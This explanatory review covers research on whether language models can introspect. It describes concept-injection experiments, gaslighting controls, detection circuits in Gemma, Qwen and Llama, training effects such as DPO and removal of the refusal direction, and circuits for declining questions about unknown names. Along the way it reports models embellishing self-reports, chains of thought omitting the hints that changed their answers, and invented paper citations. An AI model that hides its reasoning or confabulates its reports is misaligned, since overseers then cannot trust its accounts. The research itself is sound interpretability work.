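They first shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. Training on shuffled labels still gives a definite direction in the activations, but it no longer matches anything a reader could pick up from the sentences. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label. This result isn't decisive, because Ji-An and colleagues also expect models to fail on directions without a clear meaning.

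The second test is harder to answer, because it covers directions on which the models do well. Singh and colleagues trained simple probes on the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before any layer processes them. These probes predicted the labels based on the principal components at least as well as the model did, so passing the test doesn't require access to the model's later activations. The model's success is therefore no reason to think it relied on anything other than the text, although the result doesn't prove that it relied on the text.

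The same problem affects a follow-up, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models false claims, for instance that a Paris-based artist had worked in London. They measured how strongly the activations represented each answer, sorted these strengths into three groups and had the models predict the group. For the true answer, Google's Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time, while a probe given only the starting numbers for the subject and the false answer was right 57% of the time. The researchers also found that injecting the false answer shifted the model's predictions, which they take as evidence of monitoring. Singh and colleagues reply that this shows only that the representation affects the output, as many representations do.

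Later experiments on control have tried to exclude the shortcut. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) requires privileged access to the state the model has to control, and finds significant effects in only some settings across four open-weight models and three datasets. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) separates three explanations for a score that moves the right way. The model may infer from the conversation which sentences score well, it may choose sentences by consulting its own activations, or it may change how it processes a sentence regardless of who wrote it. Having a different model write the sentences rules out the second explanation, which makes the others easier to test. As the title indicates, the control seems to be limited.

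### Does an injection just push the model towards "yes"?

Concept injection avoids the shortcut that undermines neurofeedback, because nothing in the text reveals whether a concept was injected. But the injection could still change the model's answer without the model detecting anything. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens in Llama-3.1-8B.

In one experiment, researchers injected a concept into a model over one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected a thought there, comparing the logits of "YES" and "NO". With a strong injection at the first layer, the model seemed to detect it with 97.3% accuracy, after an adjustment for its usual preference for "NO". The injection raised "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 points. But it also raised "YES" by 3.22 points on factual questions with the answer no, such as whether the Earth is flat.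 Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. The accuracy figure is also misleading because the model started with "NO" ahead by 3.96 points, so even a shift of 3.19 would on average have left it answering "NO".

This settles the matter for one small model and one form of the question. It doesn't carry over directly to Claude, because Lindsey ran a similar control and found no increase in yes answers. But his control could have missed an effect, because a push too weak to make a model say that people can breathe underwater might still make it say yes when it has been told that yes and no are equally likely. Macar and colleagues and Zou and colleagues have since run controls that, in the models they studied, answer the objection that a push just makes a model more likely to say yes.

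Hahami and colleagues also designed tasks that a model can't solve just by becoming more likely to say "yes". They showed the model ten sentences, injected a concept over one of them and asked which one it was. Llama-3.1-8B was right up to 88% of the time, where chance is 10%. In another task they injected two sentences at different strengths, then swapped the strengths, and the model picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. The model succeeded at both tasks only when the injections were in the early layers, and its accuracy fell to chance by the middle of the network.

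The researchers found the reason using an easier version of the test with five sentences. After an injection at layer 2, every attention head in the next layer attended more to the affected sentence than to any other. The right answer then formed gradually. The researchers could read it from the network's state 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% of the time at layer 20, even as the disturbance itself faded. A late injection leaves too few layers for the answer to form.

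So the model can use information about where its activations were disturbed, and a bias in its answers does not fully explain the results. But this ability may be little more than noticing an odd sentence. An injection at layer 2 enters the network at nearly the same point as the words, and Hahami and colleagues did not compare it with an oddly worded sentence. They attribute the results to general-purpose mechanisms that the model also uses for ordinary text.

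### Detecting something without knowing what it is

The largest replication outside Anthropic, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), tested 821 concepts on two much bigger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. It measures noticing an injection separately from naming the concept, whereas Lindsey's pass mark combines them. Qwen noticed 53.9% of injections at its best layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. These rates leave out incoherent replies, so they aren't directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%. Neither model raised a false alarm, though the researchers ran only 30 trials without an injection for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

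"Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean".

An injection can also lead a model to the right word simply by making it more likely to say that word. Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question so that it no longer acted on the reply. Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept far less when the injection was in the later half of the network. Wrong guesses also came earlier, about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 for injections at layer 35. Both results suggest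 that the model gives a default answer unless continued steering pushes it towards the right one.

They also separated noticing an injection from naming the concept by putting the concept in the conversation. They replaced the model's original reply to the instructions, "Ok", with the concept, for example "Bread". This caused no false alarms when there was no injection. When there was an injection, it helped the models name the concept more than it helped them notice the injection. At layer 35, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%.

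These results support the idea that the models detect an anomaly and then guess at its content. Lindsey's account is partly compatible with this, since he considers it unsurprising that a model names the concept once it has noticed something. But Opus 4.1 noticed some concepts much more readily than others, and noticed concepts more readily than random directions. The content can therefore affect whether a model detects an anomaly, even if detection doesn't reveal the content. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that, after steering stops, a model keeps information that lets it pick the injected concept from a list. Lederman and Mahowald accept that this information persists but doubt that the detection mechanism uses it.

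In Lederman and Mahowald's controls, injections lowered the large models' odds of answering "yes" to plain factual questions, so these models don't show the general bias toward "yes" that Hahami and colleagues found. They do show a narrower one. At many layers, the injected models were as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that they had. Even at layer 30, where they said this of another model less often, a strong injection led Qwen to claim that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of coherent replies, and to agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. Qwen reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it gave either of these absurd answers, and Lederman and Mahowald base their claim of introspection on that difference. The 0% false alarm rate without injections doesn't reflect this problem, because the absurd answers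 appear only under injection.

### Can a model tell an injection from a strange prompt?

Singh and colleagues identified a different gap. In Lindsey's test, only the trials with an injection are unusual, so a model can pass by detecting that something is odd without detecting that its activations have been altered. They added a third kind of trial, called gaslighting, in which they inject nothing but open the prompt with many lines telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept and can't stop thinking about it.

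When the models could answer only that a thought had or had not been injected, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on ordinary trials, but they also labelled gaslighting trials as injections. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on none of the normal trials, 10.9% of the trials with a real injection, and 48.5% of the gaslighting trials.

The researchers then offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B answered as follows:

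| What the researchers did | "Nothing happened" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Gaslighting prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model reported some kind of interference on 78% of the injection trials and 45% of the gaslighting trials, so it did respond to the injections. But when it reported interference, it called it an injection only about half the time after an injection, and 38% of the time after a gaslighting prompt. The difference is in the right direction, but it is small and varies widely between concepts, so it gives no basis for trusting the model's account of what had happened to it.

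This test is harsh in some respects. A prompt that repeatedly emphasizes a concept also changes the activations, though through normal text processing, so it is reasonable for a model with only two choices to report an injected thought. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could detect a state without identifying its source. The injections their models detected best were also all made between layers 2 and 8, close to the input, where an injection may be especially hard to distinguish from text. They also couldn't test the Claude models that gave Lindsey his best results, because only Anthropic can inject concepts into Claude.

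### How many of the criteria do the results meet?

Of Lindsey's four criteria for introspection, his results best support grounding and internality. The injection causes the model's report, since the standard models never claim to detect an injection without one, and the model makes this claim before writing anything that could reveal the concept. The prefilling experiment also supports both criteria, because changing earlier activations alters what the model says it intended. These conclusions apply to detecting an injection. The injection also affects which concept the model names, but perhaps only because steering makes that word more likely.

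Accuracy is less consistent. When Opus 4.1 reports an injection, it is probably right, but it misses most injections, so the absence of a report is only weak evidence that nothing was injected. It also embellished its reports with details the experiment can't confirm, such as naming the constellations it detected as Orion and the Big Dipper. In the open models, even a report of an injection is less reliable when a strange prompt could also be the cause.

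Metacognitive representation remains unproven, and better scores can't settle the dispute. Lindsey's indirect evidence is that models answer yes to a question about their own state after an injection. But Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grows unusually large. Such a rule would be accurate, its reports would depend on the state, and it would use only internal information. They don't think it would represent the state as a state, any more than a metal strip that bends with heat represents the temperature. A signal would be stronger evidence to them if it responded to different kinds of abnormality and the model also used it for other purposes, such as hedging its answers. It would also help if the signal distinguished a large activation with no intervention from an intervention that left the activation's size unchanged.

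The case for introspection is weaker for neurofeedback. Lindsey's definition requires the information to come from inside the model, and the monitoring results don't establish that it does.

### Does injection resemble anything in ordinary use?

Models don't encounter concept injection in training. The added vector doesn't come from the earlier layers, and it persists across tokens whatever the conversation is about. The prompt also tells the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies referred to the concept. A model given no warning would probably be even less likely to report a problem unprompted.

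Prefilling is much closer to normal use than injection is. Models deny that they meant a prefilled word even without an injection, which researchers add only to find out what the denial is based on. An ability to compare their words with what they were about to say would help models resist users who write replies for them, but they don't always use it. When Gurnee and colleagues started Sonnet 4.5's reply with the option it had rejected, it usually went on to argue for that option.

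An ordinary mistake differs from both. When a model misremembers a date, the wrong date comes from the same computation that would have produced the right one, and it may fit the surrounding activations well. A detector for states that don't belong in their context could therefore miss it. To notice the mistake, the model would need a signal that tracks whether its answer is likely to be wrong, and none of these experiments tests for one.

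## Which circuits produce the report of a change?

Lindsey's injection experiments showed that changing a model's activations can cause it to report a change, but they did not show which components connect the change to the report. To find those components, outside researchers need access to a model's internals. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used Gemma 3 27B, mainly because it has openly available transcoders. They kept Lindsey's prompt and his method for making concept vectors, but tested 500 concepts instead of 50 and added each vector at layer 37 of 62.

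Gemma reported an injection on 38.2% of the trials that had one, but the rate varied widely by concept. It was 100% for "garlic", at least 90% for 55 concepts, and zero for 63 others, including "silk" and "mirrors".

Without an injection, Gemma raised no false alarms when the prompt numbered the trials from 1 to 10, as the researchers did. Some numbers outside that range set off false reports, and "Trial 30" reliably makes Gemma report a thought about apples. Qwen and Llama defaulted to the same word when they guessed wrongly in Lederman and Mahowald's tests.

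### How an injection switches off a default "no"

To find out which layers matter, the researchers replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average output from runs without an injection. At layer 45 this cut the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer. The layer 45 MLP was also the only component that clearly raised the rate of reports when the researchers copied its output from an injected run into a normal one. Replacing whole layers of attention heads had little effect.

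They then used the transcoders to look inside the MLPs. Gemma answers "no" by default, so they ranked features by how strongly each one pushes the logit of "No" above that of "Yes" and kept the top 200, which they call gates. The top-ranked gate, in layer 45, also responds to ordinary text just before a firm "no", as in "Heck no" or a shop's reply to a customer's question. It is most active when nothing is injected, and its activity falls as the researchers add or subtract more of the concept vector, so a graph of its activity against injection strength looks like an upside-down V.

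A single transcoder feature can't produce that shape directly from the injected vector. It measures how far the activation lies along one direction and outputs zero below a threshold, so its response can rise or fall as the injection grows, but it can't peak in the middle. Other features must do part of the work first. Macar and colleagues found candidates in the layers just after the injection, and call them evidence carriers. Their activity rises steadily with the strength of the injection, and they push the gates down. In simplified form, the circuit computes

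$$e_i = \max(0,\ \alpha\, d_i \cdot v - \theta_i) \qquad\qquad g = \max\Big(0,\ g_0 - \sum_i w_i e_i\Big)$$

Here $v$ is the concept vector and $\alpha$ is its strength. Carrier $i$ responds to direction $d_i$ above a threshold $\theta_i$ and lowers the gate $g$ from its resting level $g_0$ with weight $w_i$. As an invented example, suppose the gate rests at 10 and the thresholds are zero. One carrier responds to a vector and another to its opposite, and each lowers the gate by 3 per unit of strength. The gate then falls to 4 whether the strength is +2 or −2. With enough carriers, many different disturbances can lower the same gate.

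Some carriers respond to a specific subject, such as geological terms for "granite" or astronomy for "constellations". Others respond to interjections and informal phrases, and are active for several unrelated concepts. There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and each contributes very little.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they left the injection in place but returned the gates to their normal values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gate values from an injected run into a normal one, Gemma falsely reported an injection on up to 25.1% of trials. Returning 441,000 carriers to normal cut detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, but copying their values into a normal run raised it only to about 10.5%. Returning the carriers to normal during an injection also roughly doubled the activity of the top gate. This happened even for "monuments",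 a concept that Gemma never detects, apparently because injecting it lowers the gate too little.

When the top 200 features that push towards "yes" were returned to normal, detection barely changed, so an injection seems to produce a report by weakening "no" rather than by strengthening "yes".

### Why naming the concept takes different components

To study naming separately from detection, the researchers started Gemma's reply with a statement that it had detected an injected thought and let the model complete the sentence. It named the right concept 57.7% of the time. Returning the gates to normal reduced this by only a fifth, to 46.2%, but reduced detections by three quarters.

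Models detect an injected vector best when it is added in the middle layers, while their ability to name the concept keeps improving as the injection moves towards the last layers. A vector added near the end of the network can make the model say the word without detecting that anything is out of place. The model can report that something is wrong only if later layers respond to a mismatch between the vector and its context.

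The separation isn't complete. Returning the carriers to normal cut correct naming to 38.3%, so the carriers hold some information about which concept is present. But they converge on shared gates, and a lowered gate doesn't show which carriers lowered it. That could explain why the models in Lederman and Mahowald's study often noticed an injection but couldn't name the concept.

### Is there just one "yes" direction?

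A simpler explanation would also fit some of these results. Perhaps one direction in the activations makes the model answer yes, and the concepts the model "detects" are the ones whose vectors point that way.

Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into 242 that Gemma detected on at least 32% of trials and 258 that it detected less often. The difference between the average vectors of the two groups is a natural candidate for a "yes" direction. If $d$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, each concept vector splits into an amount along $d$ and a remainder:

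$$v_c = (v_c \cdot d)\,d + r_c$$

They then swapped one part at a time with the same part of a random concept from the other group. If only $d$ mattered, swapping the amount along $d$ would reverse the two groups' results, and swapping the remainder would change nothing.

| Concepts | Detection, unchanged | Amount along $d$ swapped | Remainder swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often detected | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
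| Rarely detected | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Both parts matter, and by similar amounts.

Another test uses pairs of concepts, A and B. The researchers injected A − B and then B − A. If the model reported an injection whenever the vector reached far enough along $d$, at most one of the two could work, because

$$d \cdot (A - B) = -\,d \cdot (B - A)$$

Both worked for 23.3% of pairs of often-detected concepts and 3.2% of pairs of rarely detected ones. Under the one-direction rule, both figures should be close to zero. A rule in which large values of either sign along $d$ trigger detection would be consistent with these figures, but not with the result of swapping the remainders. The researchers found three more directions, all at right angles to $d$, that each trigger detection.

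The candidate direction still accounts for 31% of the variation in detection between concepts. Injecting it during ordinary conversation makes Gemma more assertive and enthusiastic and less cautious, so some apparent detection may occur because the injected concept makes the model bolder. But the features downstream of the injection predict 62% of the variation. Gemma also kept detecting injections, with no false alarms, when the prompt let it talk about any concept or penalized it for mentioning one. This is evidence against explaining detection by a general push towards "yes" or a tendency to mention the concept.

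### Where does the ability come from?

The base version of Gemma, which was trained only to predict text, can't tell whether there has been an injection. It reports one on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without. The finished model reports one on 38.2% of trials with an injection and 0% of trials without. At this injection strength, later training hardly changed how often the model reports a real injection, but it eliminated the false reports.

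To find the stage responsible, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training. After pretraining, OLMo goes through supervised finetuning, in which it learns to imitate example replies. This left it with many false alarms, and it claimed injections less often when there was one than when there wasn't. The ability appeared at the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$), and minimizes

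$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this stage, $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains more than the rejected one. Merely making the preferred reply more likely isn't enough if the rejected one gains just as much.

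The researchers then retrained the supervised version of OLMo in different ways on the same 5,000 pairs.

| Training | Detection rate minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None (supervised version) | −11.5 points |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| Another loss that contrasts the two replies | +14.3 |
| Imitating the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| DPO with random labels | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected swapped | −21.8 |

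The contrast between better and worse replies produces the improvement, and the labels must correctly identify which reply is better. The subject hardly matters, since pairs about code, science or mathematics each gave some improvement on their own, as did pairs in other languages, although none were about injected thoughts.

These gains are modest. DPO on the base version of Gemma reached +4.6 points, against +38.2 for Google's finished model, so Google's training must include something the researchers couldn't reproduce. They also didn't find out how preference training changes the circuit. The top gate's upside-down V is much weaker in the base model, which suggests that later training builds the gate. But they examined the base model with transcoders trained on the finished model, which may describe the base model poorly. When the researchers intervened on whole MLPs, which doesn't require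 a transcoder, they found no critical layer in the base model, but that model had little ability to lose.

Supervised training can work if its examples are about injections. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attempts to train small models this way, by injecting a vector over one of ten sentences and giving the model the right answer. Macar and colleagues also cite Rivera and Africa, who used light finetuning to raise detection of steering to as much as 95.5% on new concepts, with no false alarms. In OLMo, though, the ability to detect injections is a by-product of training for something else.

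### How much of the ability do models keep hidden?

Chat models learn to deny having thoughts or inner states, and this habit could suppress accurate reports as well as false ones. Lindsey saw signs of this in some older Claude models, which tended to decline to take part in his tests. Versions of those models trained to avoid refusals did better.

Macar and colleagues tested the idea by removing the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. With a weaker injection than in the main experiments, this raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Removing random directions didn't improve detection. The gates remain after the refusal direction is removed, so the habit of denial seems to be separate from them.

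The researchers describe the increase in false alarms as modest, but its importance depends on how common injections are. If half of all trials contain one, as in the experiment, about 90% of the modified model's reports are correct. If one trial in a hundred does, the share is

$$\frac{0.638 \times 0.01}{0.638 \times 0.01 + 0.073 \times 0.99} \approx 8\%$$

In a gentler method, the researchers trained five models on pairs of replies, where the preferred reply affirms that the model has some counterpart to inner states and the rejected one denies it. Detection rose in all five, and false alarms stayed near zero. Training the models to sound emotional raised false alarms instead, and training them to hedge had no effect.

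The largest improvement came from a bias vector, a fixed list of numbers that the researchers added at one layer on every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts to make the model answer "yes" and name the concept after an injection, and answer "no" otherwise. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised the rate of detection by 75 points and the rate of both detecting and correctly naming the concept by 55 points, with no false alarms. Because the vector is the same with or without an injection, the information that distinguishes the two cases must come from the model.

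But the vector didn't make Gemma better at describing itself in general. In a faithfulness test like those described earlier, the researchers gave Gemma hints that changed its answers. With the vector, the share of chains of thought that mentioned the hint fell from 37.5% to 21.5% on one set of exam questions and from 44.6% to 19.4% on another. Gemma's ability to disown prefilled replies also fell, from 36.3% to 16.1%. Its answers in these tests were about half as long as before. The researchers conclude that the vector makes Gemma report more assertively, which helps on the injection test and hurts on the others.

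### Finding one altered word among ten

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, object to two of these methods. A transcoder is a separately trained approximation, so its features may not match the model's own computation. Free-form replies require a second language model to grade them. They instead study attention heads, which are part of the model itself, and use a task they can score exactly.

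Their prompt lists ten labelled words, such as "assess", "explore" and "suppress". The researchers either inject a concept at one of the words or change nothing, and the model must answer with the affected word's label or "none". They count whichever of the 11 allowed answers has the highest logit in the model's first output, so the model can't get a clue from its own reply. As in the ten-sentence task of Hahami and colleagues, a general push towards reporting a change wouldn't help the model choose the right label.

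They tested three small models with six sets of labels: digits, letters and number words, each in the usual order and shuffled.

| Model | Correct word named after an injection, mean (range) | "None" when nothing changed, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% (44.5–65.3%) | 89.4% (73.3–96.7%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% (27.2–71.6%) | 62.8% (13.3–96.7%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% (39.0–84.2%) | 87.8% (50.0–100%) |

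Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. The labels make a surprising difference. With shuffled digits, Llama named a word on 26 of 30 unaltered prompts, and with shuffled number words, Gemma did so on half. If a model had simply detected an intervention and could report it, its answers shouldn't depend on whether the options run from 0 to 9 in order.

The averages also overstate how well the models do. Zou and colleagues searched a large vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that worked best. For comparison, they took concepts from the bottom of a shortlist that had already passed a first round of selection. With ordered digits, Qwen located injections of these concepts only 1.7% of the time. They also tuned the layer and strength of the injections. The best layers were the first in Llama and Gemma and the fourth in Qwen, and the added vector was three to six times as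 long as the original activation. These are large changes close to the input, where Singh and colleagues found injections hard to tell apart from strange text.

A control reduces this last worry. When the researchers wrote the concept word into the list instead of injecting it, the models seldom picked it out. Injecting random vectors of the same length produced no more reports than injecting nothing. Zou and colleagues take the random-vector result as evidence against a detector that responds to any large disturbance. However, they had tuned the injection strength for concept vectors, and in Lindsey's experiments random vectors needed a higher strength.

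### Which heads detect a change, and which locate it?

In all three models, the activations at the end of the prompt show whether the model will name a word, and several layers later they also clearly show which word the researchers altered. The researchers therefore looked for one set of attention heads that determines whether the model names a word and another that determines which word it names.

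The researchers trained a mask to pick the 32 heads, 3 to 4% of each model's total, with the greatest joint effect on whether the model reports a change. They trained one mask to produce reports and another to suppress them, and about half of the heads appear in both. They call these gate heads. In injected runs, restoring the gate heads' normal outputs raised the share of "none" answers from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in Llama and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. Copying their outputs from an injected run into a normal one had the opposite effect. The researchers chose these heads for their effect on the answer, so the fairer evidence is that they had more effect than random heads from the same layers and still worked with new concepts, words and labels not used to choose them.

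One attention head in Llama and two each in Qwen and Gemma stood out for their role in reporting the location of the change. After an injection, these "router heads" attend more to the token just after the altered word. When the researchers forced them to attend to a different place in the list, Qwen named the word there in 63% of trials and Llama in 70%. Gemma did so in only 36%, and in 28% it still named the word that had been altered.

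The clearest evidence that the gate heads and router heads have separate roles comes from combining their outputs from different runs. The researchers took a normal run and copied in the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word, say the third, and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another, say the seventh. The models named the router heads' word (here, the seventh) in 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word (the third) in only 3 to 5%.

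Location information alone isn't enough to produce a report. When the researchers left an injection in place, returned the gate heads to normal and supplied the router heads with outputs from an injected run, the answer was still "none" in 54 to 76% of trials. The two groups of heads don't have strictly separate roles, though, because returning the router heads to normal also made "none" more common.

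### Could both studies describe one mechanism?

Macar and colleagues traced the report of a change to the MLPs and saw almost no effect from attention, while Zou and colleagues traced it to a few dozen attention heads. The difference may come largely from how they inject the change. Following Lindsey, Macar and colleagues keep adding the vector as the model replies, so an MLP can detect it directly at those positions. Zou and colleagues alter one word in the middle of the prompt, and only attention heads can carry information about that change to the position where the model answers. They give this as their reason for studying heads, and leave open what the MLPs do with the information after it arrives.

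So the two accounts could describe successive steps. They use "gate" for different things. Macar's gates are features that favor "no" and turn off after an injection, while Zou's are heads whose outputs can move the answer either way. Zou's gate heads in Gemma 3 12B lie between 44% and 58% of the way through the network, and Macar's most important gate in the 27B version is at 73%. The heads might collect signs of a disturbance from earlier tokens, and the later MLP features might determine whether those signs override a default answer. A direct test would be to run the ten-word task on Gemma 3 27B, patch its gate heads and see whether the layer 45 gate responds. Until someone does this, a shared mechanism is only a plausible guess, because the two accounts come from different models doing different tasks.

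The complaint about transcoders has some merit, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Macar and colleagues used their transcoders to choose what to change, then made the changes in the model itself, and the finding about the layer 45 MLP doesn't depend on transcoders. Another dictionary might produce a different list of features, though.

Whether a model reports a disturbance depends less on the size of the disturbance than on whether later components happen to be sensitive to its direction. Two studies independently support this. Macar and colleagues found that longer concept vectors are no easier to detect. Zou and colleagues compared injected concepts that the models locate well with ones they locate badly. An attention head sets the weight given to a token by multiplying a key, computed at that token, with a query, computed where the model is about to answer. Injecting the well-located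 concepts changed the keys by only 8 to 22% more than injecting the badly located ones, but the queries picked up 20 to 80% more of the change.

### What is such a circuit for?

Since models don't meet injections in training, the circuit must be a side effect of something else.

This mechanism may be a general default against unsupported claims. Macar's gates are active before an ordinary "no", and preference training on almost any subject helps models develop the ability. Such training may teach a model to deny things it has no evidence for, and an injection may happen to interfere with the denial. That would explain why false alarms disappear at the same stage. It doesn't easily explain why injections don't affect Opus 4.1's answers to plain factual questions, unless the default depends on the kind of question.

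Another possibility is that the model checks whether its current state fits the context, which could help it handle a contradiction or return to the subject after steering has pushed it away. Macar and colleagues compare this with the human sense that something "feels off". In one suggestive result, they measured the average difference between detected and undetected concepts at layer 45, after the network had processed the injection. Adding this difference to other conversations made Gemma sound surprised, but adding the same difference measured at the injection layer didn't.

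Neither possibility requires the model to represent its own state as a state. Singh and colleagues imagined a rule that reports a change whenever an activation looks unusual, and many weak signals that lower a default "no" are a more elaborate version of that rule. Zou and colleagues argue that their result goes further, because location information that reaches the router heads doesn't translate directly into a report. Their result does show an intermediate step that can block the report, but such a step could work without representing anything about the model itself.

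If the circuit also caught ordinary mistakes, the bias vector, which strengthens reports of injections, might also help Gemma spot invented content. With the vector, Gemma's accuracy at this rose from 73.9% to 74.7% in dialogues, stayed at 49.0% in question answering, and fell from 70.9% to 67.9% in summaries. This is weak evidence against a shared mechanism, because the vector seems to work partly by bypassing the main gate, and because the test covers errors in text given to Gemma, not errors it is making as it writes.

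## How does a model represent that its answer may be wrong?

The bias vector that made Gemma much better at reporting injections hardly helped it spot invented content, so a different mechanism probably detects ordinary mistakes. Researchers have found candidates at different stages of answering a question. One acts before the model writes anything and depends on whether the model recognizes a name in the question. Another compares the numbers in a written solution. A third evaluates how well a finished answer fits the question.

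### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Training a model only to continue text does not reward it for admitting ignorance. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without any chat formatting, it continued with "pickleball". The model had no information about anyone with that name, but a sentence that starts this way usually ends with a sport. When they asked it in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and wrote that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

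Ferrando and three co-authors (2024) had already found part of the mechanism behind such apologies. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they used sparse autoencoders to study why models invent facts. They found some latents that are active when a model recognizes an athlete or a film it can recall facts about, and others that are active when it doesn't. Steering with these latents could make the model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about unknown ones that it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

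Lindsey and colleagues traced how recognition leads to an answer. On the Batkin question, features related to sport push the model to name a sport, but a stronger parallel path pushes it to apologize. This path runs through a group of "can't answer" features, which are also active when the model responds that it lacks information or that a question rests on a false premise. Features that respond to almost any chat activate this group directly, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names also activate the group, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

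For a question about Michael Jordan, the model has to turn this default off. Features related to Jordan activate features for known entities and known answers, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. The arrangement resembles the injection circuit in Gemma, where a default "no" stands until other features push it down. In simplified form, the push to decline is

$$c = \max(0,\ b + u - k)$$

where $b$ comes from the chat format, $u$ from the unfamiliar-name features and $k$ from the features for known entities and answers. The model declines if $c$ is larger than the push to give some answer. As an invented example, let $b$ be 5, $u$ be 3 and the push to answer be 4. For Batkin, $k$ is 0 and $c$ is 8, so the model declines. For Jordan, $k$ might be 12, which brings $c$ down to 0. A name that the model half recognizes might have a $k$ of 5. Then $c$ is 3, and the model answers anyway.

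To test the circuit, the researchers boosted the known-answer features on the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport, and sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

### When recognizing the name isn't enough

This circuit responds to the name, and a model can recognize a name without knowing the fact the user wants. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. The model replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers who ran the experiment.

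The known-answer features explain the difference. On the Batson question, none of the identified features were active, and when the researchers activated them, the model invented a paper. On the Karpathy question, several were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the "can't answer" features recovered and the model declined. The model was familiar enough with Karpathy to cancel its default refusal but didn't know enough to answer correctly, so it produced a plausible guess.

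*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examines the distinction between familiarity and factual reliability in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The study uses well-known and more obscure athletes, cities, writers and musicians to look for signs of familiarity in a model's activations before it starts its answer, and tests whether those signs indicate how reliable the answer is. According to the paper's subtitle, a measure called activation dispersion separates the two.

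The evidence for the circuit in Claude comes from tests on a handful of names. Lindsey and colleagues were also surprised that activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question wasn't enough to make the model decline, and that most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The general idea has better support than these details, because Ferrando's team had already reached it with a different method.

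### Checking a sum without redoing it

A familiarity check can't catch an arithmetic error, because every number is familiar. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how models judge worked solutions to simple word problems. In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more. The solution adds the numbers and then states the answer. The prompt ends with "The above reasoning is", and the model has to continue with a word such as "valid" or "invalid".

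The researchers planted errors in the sum, the final answer, or both. They counted a model as right only if it rejected the faulty solution and also accepted a matching correct one.

| Model | Parameters | Error in the sum only | Same error in sum and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 87.7% | 12.3% |
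| Phi-3-Mini | 3.8 billion | 89.5% | 41.0% |

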